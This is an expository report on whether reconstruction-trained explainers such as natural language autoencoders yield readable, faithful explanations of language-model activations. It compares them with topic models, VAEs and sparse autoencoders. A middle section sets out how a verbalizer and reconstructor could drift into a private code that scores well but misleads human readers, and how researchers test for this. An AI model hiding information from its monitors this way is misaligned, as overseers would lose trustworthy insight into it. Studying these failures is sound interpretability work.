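# Whether training for reconstruction alone produces explanations that people can read

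## What a reconstruction objective rewards and what it leaves open

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to reproduce its input from a restricted code, usually called the bottleneck. An encoder turns the input into the code, and a decoder produces an approximation of the input from the code alone. Training adjusts both together to bring the approximation closer to the input. The code is restricted because the network could simply copy the input if the code could hold as much information as the input. In most autoencoders, the code is a short list of numbers that means nothing to a person.

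*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, May 2026) describes an autoencoder whose bottleneck is English prose. The input to a natural language autoencoder (NLA) is an activation, the list of numbers that represents the internal state of the language model under study (the target model) at one layer and one position in the text. A second language model, the verbalizer, writes a few short paragraphs about the activation, and a third, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from those paragraphs. The reconstruction objective compares the predicted activation with the original and does not measure whether the paragraphs are good English or true.

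The team tried this on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before Claude had written the rhyme, the verbalizer produced fluent paragraphs about humorous verse and a rabbit. Claude then ended the couplet with "rabbit". The same output also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement for general readers, gives the phrase as an example of an invented detail. Training that compared lists of numbers had somehow produced readable English that was partly right and partly made up.

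### Squared error and the fraction of variance explained

The usual measure of closeness is squared error, the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of the original and the reconstruction. If the activation is (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstruction is (0.8, 0.6), the squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Real activations have thousands of entries. The NLA researchers rescale each activation to length one before computing the error, so that only its direction counts.

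A raw error is hard to interpret, because it depends on how much the activations differ from each other to begin with. Researchers therefore report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions ÷ average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

Suppose that always guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA reduces it to 0.15. The FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A system that does no better than the mean scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8. The formula compares vectors with vectors and does not include the text of the explanation, so an FVE of 0.70 does not mean that the explanation is 70 per cent right.

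Squared error does not reward every kind of information. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. An activation of length one points right, left, up or down with equal probability. Without an explanation, the decoder has to guess. If it guesses "right", its squared error is 0 when the truth is right, 4 when it is left, and 2 when it is up or down, so 2 on average. The explanation "horizontal" is true and rules out half the possibilities, but the decoder must still choose between right and left. Its error is then 0 or 4, which is again 2 on average. More generally, the lowest error a decoder can expect from a given text depends only on the mean of the activations compatible with that text, so information that does not change this mean is not rewarded.

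### Next-token prediction as compression

The target models are themselves trained on an objective closely related to reconstruction. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its penalty, the log loss, is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, which is also the length in bits of an ideal code for that token under the model's probabilities.

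Arithmetic coding links prediction to compression. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the procedure by encoding the string "AIXI". The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The model gives the first letter, A, a probability of 0.45, so the coder keeps the stretch from 0 to 0.45. After an A, the model gives I a probability of 0.6, so the coder keeps six tenths of that stretch, from 0.09 to 0.36. Each symbol multiplies the interval's width by its predicted probability, and specifying a number inside the final interval takes about −log₂(width) bits. For "AI" the width is 0.27, which takes about 1.9 bits, the sum of the log loss on A (1.15) and on I (0.74). Rounding adds a bit or two for the whole message. Better prediction therefore produces shorter files. Not counting the model's own size, Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model trained mainly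 on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their raw size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG.

A good compressor may not provide a practical way to predict what comes next. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves that predictors and compressors are interchangeable to within 2 bits if the compressor preserves the dictionary order of its inputs. Without that condition, the equivalence fails if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, as cryptographers widely believe. One scheme can then compress some data to the theoretical minimum even though every efficient next-token predictor does badly on it.

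A short code also doesn't have to be readable. The arithmetic code for "AIXI" is 0101010. If the encoder swapped every 0 and 1 and the decoder swapped them back, every file would stay the same length.

### The recoding argument

The same manoeuvre works when the code is English. Take any encoder and decoder that have learned together, and change them as follows.

1. Choose a one-to-one relabelling of texts, so that every possible text has a replacement and no two texts share one.
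2. Have the encoder write the replacement wherever it would have written the original.
3. Have the decoder reverse the replacement before it does anything else.
4. The decoder now works from the same text as before, returns the same vector and gets the same loss.

If E is the encoder, D the decoder and σ an invertible relabelling of the explanations, the relabelled pair computes D(σ⁻¹(σ(E(h)))), which equals D(E(h)). *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that the relabelling leaves unchanged every score that depends only on this round trip, including FVE. The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who held that a signal's meaning is just the convention that sender and receiver settle into.

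Four invented inputs are enough to see it work:

| Passage behind the activation | Original code | Relabelled code | Squared error, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyhound racing | "dogs" | "bread" | 0.10 |
| A sourdough recipe | "bread" | "chess" | 0.20 |
| A chess opening | "chess" | "taxes" | 0.12 |
| A tax form | "taxes" | "dogs" | 0.18 |

Both codes have an average error of 0.15 and, with a baseline of 0.50, an FVE of 0.70. Someone who reads the relabelled codes at face value gets all four passages wrong. Four labels can be assigned to four inputs in 24 ways, all with the same loss, but only one is correct when read as English. The labels need not even be words. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a verbalizer that writes strings like "bagh kel kel 35;;", which its partner decodes perfectly. Wording that carries information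 only to the partner trained alongside the verbalizer is a private code.

The argument establishes that good scores and misleading text can go together, but not that training will arrive at all of these codes equally often. Denamganaï allows that reconstruction and usefulness to a reader may well correlate among the NLAs people actually train. A network would also need something like an impossibly large lookup table to scramble every possible paragraph at random. But a pair of networks could easily swap the names of two kings, or "rewarded" and "penalized", and leave the rest of the language alone, and human readers would be least likely to notice small, regular relabellings like these.

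In early experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose.

### What can break the tie

The loss is equal across all these codes, so something else must make the text come out as English. Several factors could do this, in different ways.

The starting weights influence which convention an NLA learns for its words. Both halves of Anthropic's NLA begin as copies of the target model and then go through a warm start, which is supervised training on example explanations before reconstruction training begins. Both therefore already use "dogs" to mean dogs. To reach the relabelled column of the table, both would have to change at once. If only the verbalizer starts to write "bread" for greyhounds, the reconstructor returns the sourdough vector and the error jumps. Training in small steps therefore tends to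 keep the convention it started from, even a bad one. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, started one NLA from deliberately false explanations. It reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal one, while 99.3% of its claims remained unsupported by the text.

A penalty can hold the verbalizer near its starting point more directly. The KL penalty in the NLA recipe grows as the verbalizer's word probabilities move away from those of a reference model, here the verbalizer as it was after the warm start. Gibberish is penalized heavily because the reference model would almost never write it. A wrong name or date is probably penalized much less. Where the reference model spreads its probability over many names, the verbalizer can write a false one without moving far from those probabilities. The penalty therefore probably protects fluency better than factual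 accuracy.

A frozen decoder would block the recoding argument at its third step. If the decoder already interprets "bread" as bread and nobody retrains it, training cannot give the word a new meaning shared by the verbalizer and decoder, though the verbalizer might still learn to exploit the decoder's existing quirks. NLA training lacks this safeguard because it updates both halves together. Denamganaï checked trained NLAs for private code by giving one NLA's explanations to another NLA's reconstructor, in a test of telling true accounts of a conversation from false ones. On explanations of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, the outside reconstructor did no worse than the one trained with the verbalizer. On explanations of Google's Gemma-3-12B, the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer did better when the true account kept its original wording, which suggests some private code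 in that NLA. The reconstructors did poorly on this test even with explanations from the verbalizers they were trained with, so the Qwen result doesn't establish that its NLA is free of private code.

A length limit discourages text that carries no information about the activation. Zhang and Turner appended the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting explanation, and training eliminated it in fewer than 100 iterations. They attribute this to the 150-token limit, because a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space that could be used to distinguish one activation from another. The limit also stops the verbalizer from copying out a long input in full. But a dense private code would satisfy the limit at least as well as a plain English sentence.

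Finally, the structure of the data limits which relabellings work equally well. Real inputs lack the perfect symmetry of four unrelated topics. A passage about greyhounds resembles one about terriers, and a network of limited size will do better if it gives similar inputs similar codes. This rules out relabellings that scatter similar inputs at random, but still allows those that preserve the similarities, such as exchanging dogs and cats throughout. Image autoencoders face the same difficulty. An impossibility theorem shows that identifying the true factors requires some assumption about the model or the data.

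### Legible, informative, supported, faithful

"Readable" and "true" are too coarse for the evidence on these systems. Four properties need separate names.

- An explanation is legible if a person can read it in its ordinary meaning, whether or not it is true.
- It is informative if a reader who sees only the explanation can answer questions about the input or the model correctly.
- A claim in it is supported if the source text bears it out. A claim that the source does not support, or contradicts, is a confabulation.
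- It is faithful if it correctly describes what the activation encodes or what the model computes with it.

Lek and colleagues give an example of an explanation that is legible, if clumsy, but only partly informative. The source text was "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The explanation included the words "his actual full name is Kristopher Ellis", then gave two more names, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. A reader could correctly answer that the passage gives somebody's real name, but would get the name wrong because the explanation's names are confabulated. It is harder to say whether any of the explanation is faithful. The invented surnames sound similar to "Grizzell", so perhaps the activation encodes something about the ending of the name and the verbalizer filled in the rest, but we can't tell from the text alone.

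A reconstruction objective may well reward such near misses. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) calls a claim grounded when flipping it worsens the reconstruction. It distinguishes this from truth, because a reconstruction can depend on a claim's wording even when the claim is false.

Support and faithfulness are the pair that people most easily confuse. Šekrst and Geld discuss an explanation in which a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is the model deciding to soften bad news. If the source is a rejection letter, anyone can check it for those words, but nobody can confirm from the letter that the model is deciding to soften bad news, because that is a claim about what the state does inside the model. Replacing that claim with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the reconstruction score only as much as the new wording moves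 the predicted vector. To find out which account is right, a researcher has to intervene on the state and see whether the model's output changes in the way the explanation implies.

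## Topic models and image autoencoders

Long before anyone tried to describe a language model's activations in English, two kinds of system learned compact codes from unlabelled data and appeared to find human categories in it. Topic models group the words of a document collection into themes, and image autoencoders sometimes develop a code dimension for a property such as rotation or size. Researchers in both fields eventually checked how well the codes matched human categories, and for images they also worked out much of what causes the match.

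### How a topic model compresses documents

A topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics and ignores the order of the words. A topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. All the documents share the same topics, and only the proportions are specific to each document. With 50 topics, the model represents an article as 50 numbers that add up to 1.

To get from these numbers back to words, the model adds up the contributions of the topics:

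P(word in document) = sum over topics of (topic's share of the document × word's probability in that topic)

Suppose an article is 70% one topic, in which the word "patient" has a probability of 0.02, and 30% another, in which it has a probability of 0.001. The model then gives "patient" a probability of 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0143. Fitting adjusts the topics and each document's topic shares to raise the probability of the words that occur. Topic models use log loss, as language models do, but they predict words from the document's topic shares instead of the preceding words.

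A topic that gives high probability to both "doctor" and "patient" helps describe articles compactly, because the two words tend to appear in the same articles. A person, not the model, names the topic "health" after looking at its most probable words.

### Word intrusion and topic intrusion

In the 2000s, developers often judged a topic model by its held-out likelihood, the probability it assigns to the words of documents not used to fit it. This measures prediction but doesn't assess the topics themselves, which practitioners generally assumed were meaningful. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) tested this assumption with two tasks for human readers.

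In word intrusion, a reader sees the five most probable words of one topic mixed in random order with a sixth word, the intruder, and tries to pick out the intruder. The intruder has a low probability in that topic but a high one in some other topic, so readers can't spot it just because it is rare. Most people quickly pick "apple" out of "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but they can only guess with "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire". The score is the share of readers who find the intruder, and the expected score from guessing is one in six.

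In topic intrusion, a reader sees a document's title and opening sentences along with four topics, each represented by its eight most probable words. Three of the topics have the largest shares in the document, and the fourth, the intruder, has a small share. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the intruder's share to the share of the topic the reader picked. It is 0 when the reader finds the intruder and strongly negative when the reader picks a topic with a large share instead. Topic intrusion is closer to a test of whether the document supports the topics assigned to it, while word intrusion tests whether people can make sense of a topic.

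The team fitted three types of model, each with 50, 100 and then 150 topics, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) makes no assumption about how topics are distributed within documents. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) assumes that topics' shares of a document vary almost independently. The correlated topic model (CTM) allows some topics to occur together more often than others. Eight paid online workers did each task.

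CTM generally predicted the words in unseen articles best. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, it ranked those words 852nd on average out of a vocabulary of 15,273, compared with 930th for LDA and 945th for pLSI. But CTM did worst on word intrusion and generally worst on topic intrusion. LDA usually did best on word intrusion. Within each kind of model, versions with higher likelihood also tended to have lower word-intrusion scores. Chang and colleagues suggest that as topics become more fine-grained, they become less useful to people.

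The evidence that higher likelihood harms readability is fairly weak. Each of those trend lines has only three points, one for each number of topics. The word-intrusion test may also have been unfair to CTM, since an intruder from a closely correlated topic can fit in well. The evidence is much stronger for the more modest conclusion that held-out likelihood is a poor guide to which model people will find readable.

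One LDA topic had the top words "committee, legislation, proposal, republican, taxis", and seven of eight readers chose "taxis" as the intruder although it belonged to the topic. In topic intrusion, readers' choices matched the model's topic assignments for the article about the Lindy Hop, a dance, but not for the article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce. *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017) pointed out a flaw in the topic-intrusion score. If a model gives every topic nearly the same share of a document, the ratio is close to 1 and its logarithm close to 0, so the model gets a nearly perfect score whatever readers choose.

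### Replacing the readers with a formula

Human tests are slow and expensive, so developers turned to automated coherence scores. The usual one is normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict:

NPMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))] ÷ −log P(a, b)

If two words each occur in 1% of text windows and together in 0.5%, their NPMI is log 50 ÷ log 200, or about 0.74. Unrelated words score about 0. A topic's score combines the scores of all pairs of its top words.

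NPMI had agreed reasonably well with human judgments of older models. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) examined forty papers on newer, neural topic models that claimed better coherence, and found that none had used human evaluation. They then compared LDA with two neural models, using at least fifteen crowdworkers per topic. One of the neural models, D-VAE, had clearly the best NPMI scores. People identified intruders more often in D-VAE's topics but rated LDA's topics higher, and the differences were small. Even with the best automated scores, about a fifth of the significant differences they showed between models did not appear in human judgments.

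NPMI was part of the trouble because it favours esoteric topics. "Spore, basidia, spores, mycologist, hyphae" scored 0.456, while "station, line, bridge, railway, trains" scored only 0.274. Respondents said they knew the words over 90% of the time for LDA but only 70% of the time for D-VAE. The human test can also miss coherent topics. Only 23% of readers found the intruder in a topic with "bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year, market", which looks incoherent unless one knows that the *Times* printed property listings. Someone who knew the newspaper well might have recognized the topic at once.

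The more recent *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) tests topics in a way closer to how people use them. Annotators read a topic's words and some of its documents, wrote a label, and then judged how well other documents fitted that label. LDA did at least as well as its modern competitors. On Wikipedia articles, agreement between annotators about the fit was 0.71 for LDA and 0.55 and 0.57 for the two newer models, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On summaries of bills in the US Congress, it fell to between 0.31 and 0.37 for all three. People could name the topics in the bill summaries but didn't agree much on which documents belonged in them. The best language models tested as substitute annotators were statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator, which makes such tests much cheaper.

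Automated coherence scores still don't always match human judgments. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) asked philosophy students to judge topics from 16,917 articles in the philosophy of science. Of six models, Top2Vec had the best automated coherence but the worst word-intrusion accuracy, 69%. BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence but the best accuracy, 90%. The confidence intervals were wide, and some intruders were harder to spot than others, although correcting for this difference did not change the models' ranking. Top2Vec came first when students judged whether eight words came from one topic or two. Its topics were apparently easy to tell apart even when the words within each topic were not closely related.

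### The variational autoencoder and its β

An ordinary autoencoder turns an image into one exact list of numbers. A variational autoencoder (VAE) gives each code dimension a mean μ and a spread σ, draws a random number from the bell curve they define, and passes that number to the decoder. Training minimizes

reconstruction error + β × ½ × sum over dimensions of (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

The second part is a KL penalty for moving away from a bell curve with mean (μ) 0 and standard deviation (σ) 1. A dimension that carries no information about the image keeps μ = 0 and σ = 1 and has a penalty of zero. One that places an image at μ = 1 with σ = 0.1 has a penalty of ½ × (1 + 0.01 + 4.61 − 1), or about 2.3. Because precise information raises the penalty, the network scores best by using it where it improves the reconstruction most. The objective includes more than reconstruction, but no part of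 it refers to human categories.

The original VAE has β = 1. In *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) raised β to penalize information in the code more heavily. Their main test set contained 737,280 images, covering every combination of three shapes, 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions, six sizes and 40 rotations. With β = 4 and ten code dimensions, one dimension followed horizontal position, another vertical position and another size. Two more followed rotation, roughly as a sine and a cosine. Researchers call a code disentangled when each dimension responds to one such factor and hardly at all to the others.

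To measure this, the team generated pairs of images that shared one factor and differed at random in the rest. A simple classifier then predicted the shared factor from the average differences between the paired images' codes. It was right 99.2% of the time with the β-VAE and 61.6% with the ordinary VAE. Principal component analysis (PCA), a much older linear method that finds the directions in which data vary most, reached 84.9%.

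Better disentanglement often came with blurrier reconstructions, so reconstruction quality was a poor indicator of readability here too. The team recommended choosing β with the help of labels, or by changing one dimension at a time and looking at the resulting images. Results were less clear-cut on photographs of celebrities, where one dimension turned an elderly man into a younger woman. A person can describe that change easily but would normally count it as two factors.

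### Why the data alone cannot settle the axes

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can find the right factors from the data alone. For any two or more independent factors z with a joint density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although each coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. This is similar to the recoding argument, but for continuous factors.

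1. Suppose that a program draws pictures from a position p and a size s, which are independent and follow the same standard bell curve.
2. Define a = (p + s)/√2 and b = (p − s)/√2. This rotates the axes by 45 degrees. The new numbers are again independent and follow the same bell curve, but each mixes position with size.
3. A second program takes a and b, undoes the rotation, and draws the picture as before. It produces the same pictures with the same frequencies.
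4. A learner that sees only pictures cannot tell which program made them. If its code separates p from s, it mixes a with b, and the other way round.

The rotation is easy with bell curves, but the theorem also covers other distributions, such as a uniform one. It implies that success depends on assumptions built into the model and on data that fit them, so learning may still work in practice.

In the accompanying experiment, the team trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE variants, six penalty strengths, seven datasets and 50 random seeds, the numbers that fix the starting weights and other chance elements of a run. The choice of variant explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average. Variant and penalty strength together explained 59%. The seed accounted for the rest, and differences in seed could make a run with poor settings score higher than one with good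 settings.

Locatello and colleagues tested whether the reconstruction error, the KL penalty and other quantities that need no labels could identify a good run, and found no consistent relationship with disentanglement. Reusing settings that had worked elsewhere hardly helped. When they changed both the dataset and the metric, the reused settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen model only 54.9% of the time. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer version of the study, also reports that the metrics do not always agree on what counts as disentangled.

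### An accident of the noise

VAE codes line up with human factors better than they would by luck if all rotations of a code were equally good. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced this to a simplification in the usual design, in which the encoder adds noise to each code dimension independently. Designers probably chose independent noise because it is easy to compute, but it also means that rotating the code can increase the training loss.

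Their worked example has two code numbers, x and y, and a decoder that outputs (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y). Noise with spreads σx and σy causes an expected squared error of 50σx² + 3σy². The KL penalty in effect limits total precision, here by fixing the product of the spreads. If that product is 1, the error is lowest, at 24.5, when x is precise and y is noisy. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees and the decoder undoes the rotation, the output without noise stays the same, but the error from noise becomes 30.5σx² + 22.5σy², with a minimum of 52.4. The minimum is higher because both new dimensions affect the output considerably, so leaving either one imprecise adds substantial error.

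The training loss is lowest when the code dimensions affect the image in directions at right angles to each other and, where possible, differ greatly in importance. PCA finds much the same arrangement, and a VAE does so separately around each image. Two groups tested this explanation by letting the noise be correlated across dimensions, which removes the preference for particular axes.

| Experiment | Disentanglement with independent noise | With correlated noise allowed |
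|---|---|---|
| Rolínek and colleagues, 2D shapes | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Simon and colleagues, 2D shapes | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Simon and colleagues, 3D shapes | 0.53 | 0.18 |

The two groups used different scores, so only the drop within each row is meaningful. Scores also varied a lot between seeds, especially for the 3D shapes with independent noise.

The lower two rows come from *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, in which Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) prove that the factors can be recovered, up to their order and scale, if each changes the image in a direction at right angles to the others, every combination of values can occur, and some technical conditions hold. The factors need not be statistically independent. In 720 training runs on artificial data, models with and without the right-angle constraint fitted the data equally well, but the unconstrained ones consistently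 failed to recover the factors. Simon and colleagues seem to have found a good candidate for the assumptions that the impossibility theorem requires, although they present their result as a challenge to the theorem. Some concepts people care about, such as age and gender in photographs of faces, may well not satisfy those assumptions.

### Where the match with human categories came from

A topic model can't easily develop a code that people can't read, because its decoder is a table of real words. It can number its topics in any order, but to predict an article about hospitals it has to put probability on "patient". Readers look at that table, not at the 50 numbers that represent the article. The words in a topic tend to belong together because writers tend to keep to one subject throughout an article. When writers follow a format instead, the topic reflects the format, as with the bedrooms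 and taxes in the property listings. Chang and colleagues also helped make the topics readable by removing very common words and proper nouns before fitting. They removed proper nouns because these had required too much encyclopedic knowledge from early participants.

Pixels, unlike words, don't individually mean anything to a reader. The independent noise selects directions in which images differ a lot, and these match the directions a person would name only if the images happen to vary along them. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) cites work from 2021 that found this dependence on the dataset, and notes that researchers have tested the idea almost entirely on synthetic images. For the 2D shapes, the experimenters varied position, size and rotation in every combination, then scored the codes against those same factors. The model is less likely to capture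 a factor that changes few pixels, however important it is to people, and Higgins and colleagues found that a high β could lose such factors altogether. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) reports that in over 100,000 experiments, the standard variants showed a related bias toward separating features of low complexity.

Even on suitable images, the results vary so much with the random seed that someone has to use labels or look through the pictures to pick out the runs with readable axes.

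## Neurons and sparse features in language models

A network trained only to predict text has no bottleneck designed for people to read. But it must still represent whatever helps it predict what comes next, and some of that may correspond to a category people have a word for. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) reports an example.

### The sentiment neuron

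The network learned from over 82 million Amazon product reviews (about 38 billion bytes), without labels showing which were favourable. It read them one byte, or roughly one character, at a time and learned to predict the next byte. It stored what it had read so far in 4,096 numbers, called units or neurons.

The team then fitted simple classifiers to the 4,096 numbers, using labelled reviews, and found that one unit tracked sentiment almost by itself. On IMDB film reviews, its final value fell into two clearly separated groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A single cut-off on this unit classified 92.30% of test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together.

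The unit also affected the text the network generated. When the team held the unit at its positive setting, the network produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever! Stays in place and holds it's shape." At the negative setting, it produced "They didn't fit either" and "Lesson learned to avoid." The control was imperfect, since one negative sample opened with "Great little item" before a complaint about fitting it to a crib. But the intervention is good evidence that "sentiment" accurately describes what the unit does.

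Predicting reviews would require something like this because a reviewer's opinion affects word choice throughout. Why the information ended up in one unit instead of being spread over hundreds is less obvious, but part of the reason is probably that such networks apply nonlinear functions to each unit separately. A plain autoencoder can rotate its code and undo the rotation later without affecting its reconstruction, but here a rotation would change what the network computes. Like the independent noise in a VAE, these separate nonlinearities give individual units a special status, although they don't guarantee that people have a word for what each unit does.

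Radford and colleagues described one interpretable unit out of 4,096, and they needed labels to find it. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that most interpretability research still focuses on concepts people readily understand, while concepts that matter to a model but have no human name remain underexplored. We can't learn how common those other concepts are by starting the search from human categories.

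### Superposition

Most of today's language models are transformers, whose neurons sit in blocks called MLPs. Each neuron computes one number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream, the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. Many of these neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in a small language model fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

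The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a blog post for general readers, illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts as directions in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart. The network checks for a concept by measuring how far its current state extends in that concept's direction.

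- If only "dog" is active, with strength 1, the check for "dog" gives 1. The two neighbouring concepts each give 0.31, and the remaining two give −0.81. The network can ignore these smaller readings.
- If "dog" and "heart" are active together and "apple" lies between them, the two arrows add up to an arrow of length 0.62 pointing at "apple". The check for "apple" gives 0.62, but "dog" and "heart" give only 0.19 each.

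Superposition works only if few concepts are active at once. This is plausible for language, since most passages have nothing to do with most subjects. Anthropic's researchers showed that a toy network with 30 neurons could handle 400 features in roughly this way. Each neuron takes part in many features, so interpreting neurons one by one would not work.

A neuron can mix several features even without superposition. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network could have no more features than neurons and still store them along rotated axes, so that every neuron mixes several. The image autoencoders had the same problem. Other neurons in language models seem to represent only one feature. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* searched seven models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 features. Early layers represented many of them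 with small combinations of neurons, but middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to the broader context of a passage.

### What a sparse autoencoder optimizes

If a model stores features as overlapping directions, a second network might be able to recover them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary, in which every entry is a direction. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list z, which is many times longer than x but mostly zeros. Its decoder multiplies each number in z by the corresponding direction and adds up the results to get the reconstruction x̂. The standard loss is the average of

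‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values in z)

The first part is squared error, and the second is a penalty on total activity, weighted by λ. Some designs, such as TopK, instead keep a fixed number of the largest entries and set the rest to zero.

The sparsity term in an SAE favors some dictionary directions over others that would reconstruct the activations equally well. Suppose two dictionary entries point at right angles, and an activation needs only the first, at strength 2. The penalty is 2λ. If both entries rotate by 45 degrees, the SAE can still reconstruct the activation perfectly, but it needs both entries at strength 1.41, which raises the penalty to 2.83λ.

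The axes learned through sparse reconstruction may not be the ones a person would choose or the ones the model uses. Suppose the target model represents "French" and "legal language" as separate directions at right angles, but the two always occur together in the training data. If the sparsity penalty is λ times the total strength of the active entries, two entries at strength 1 incur a penalty of 2λ. A single entry pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction at strength 1.41, with a penalty of only 1.41λ. Someone could easily read that entry as "French legal text" and wrongly conclude that the model represents the two as one feature. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that if two features always occur together, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without additional assumptions. The sparsity penalty rewards using few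 entries, and people hoped that this would also make the entries readable.

Researchers can test part of this hope by making artificial activations from known features and checking whether an SAE finds those features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them together to make each activation. They gave the SAEs 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active ones, matching how they had built the data.

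When all the directions were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, one of these three, came close to only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%, so the task was solvable. The team then made some directions much more common than others, as in real models. All four now explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Anthropic's NLAs explain a similar share of the variance, although an English bottleneck may well fail in different ways.

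### Labelling a feature and scoring the label

Entries in an SAE's dictionary are identified only by number. To name an entry, researchers collect the passages that activate it most and ask a language model what the passages have in common. The first widely used method for checking the answer was simulation scoring, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023 for individual neurons.

1. A language model sees passages marked with how strongly the neuron fired on each token, and writes a short explanation.
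2. A simulator, also a language model, sees new passages and the explanation, but not the neuron's real values. It predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token.
3. The score is based on the correlation between the predicted and real values.

Suppose a neuron's values on "the old dog and wolf" are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 6, and the explanation is "dogs". A simulator that predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0 has a correlation of 0.75 with the real values, because it misses "wolf" but is close or exact on the other four words. In this report's terms, simulation tests whether the explanation is informative about when the neuron fires, but not what the model does with the neuron's output.

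Simulation takes a lot of compute, so later work mostly uses classification. In detection, a language model reads the explanation and picks out the passages in which the feature is active. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are on the right ones. A low score on any of these tests may mean that the feature is incoherent or just that the explainer described it badly. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* therefore adapts the tests to work without an explanation, much as word intrusion tests a topic without needing a name for it, and compares the scores with human judgments.

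### Features from random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked what score an SAE would get on a network that had learned nothing. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made a version of each with random weights. They trained SAEs on the activations of both versions, sampled 100 features from each SAE, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write and test explanations of them.

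On the largest model Heap and colleagues tested, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider on the smallest models, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers had also found that such scores could be used to distinguish trained models from random ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model a new random vector for each token, so "dog" was represented differently every time it appeared. The scores then fell to about chance.

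The control suggests that the readable features came from the text. Even a random network receives the same starting vector each time the word "dog" appears, and some trace of that vector survives through the layers. An SAE can pick up the trace, and a language model can correctly label the resulting feature "the word dog", even though the network has done nothing interesting with the word. The usual scores didn't measure how many distinct tokens activated each feature. When Heap and colleagues measured this, they found a difference between random and trained networks. Features from random networks tended to respond to one token or a handful at every depth, while features from trained networks responded to more varied tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features.

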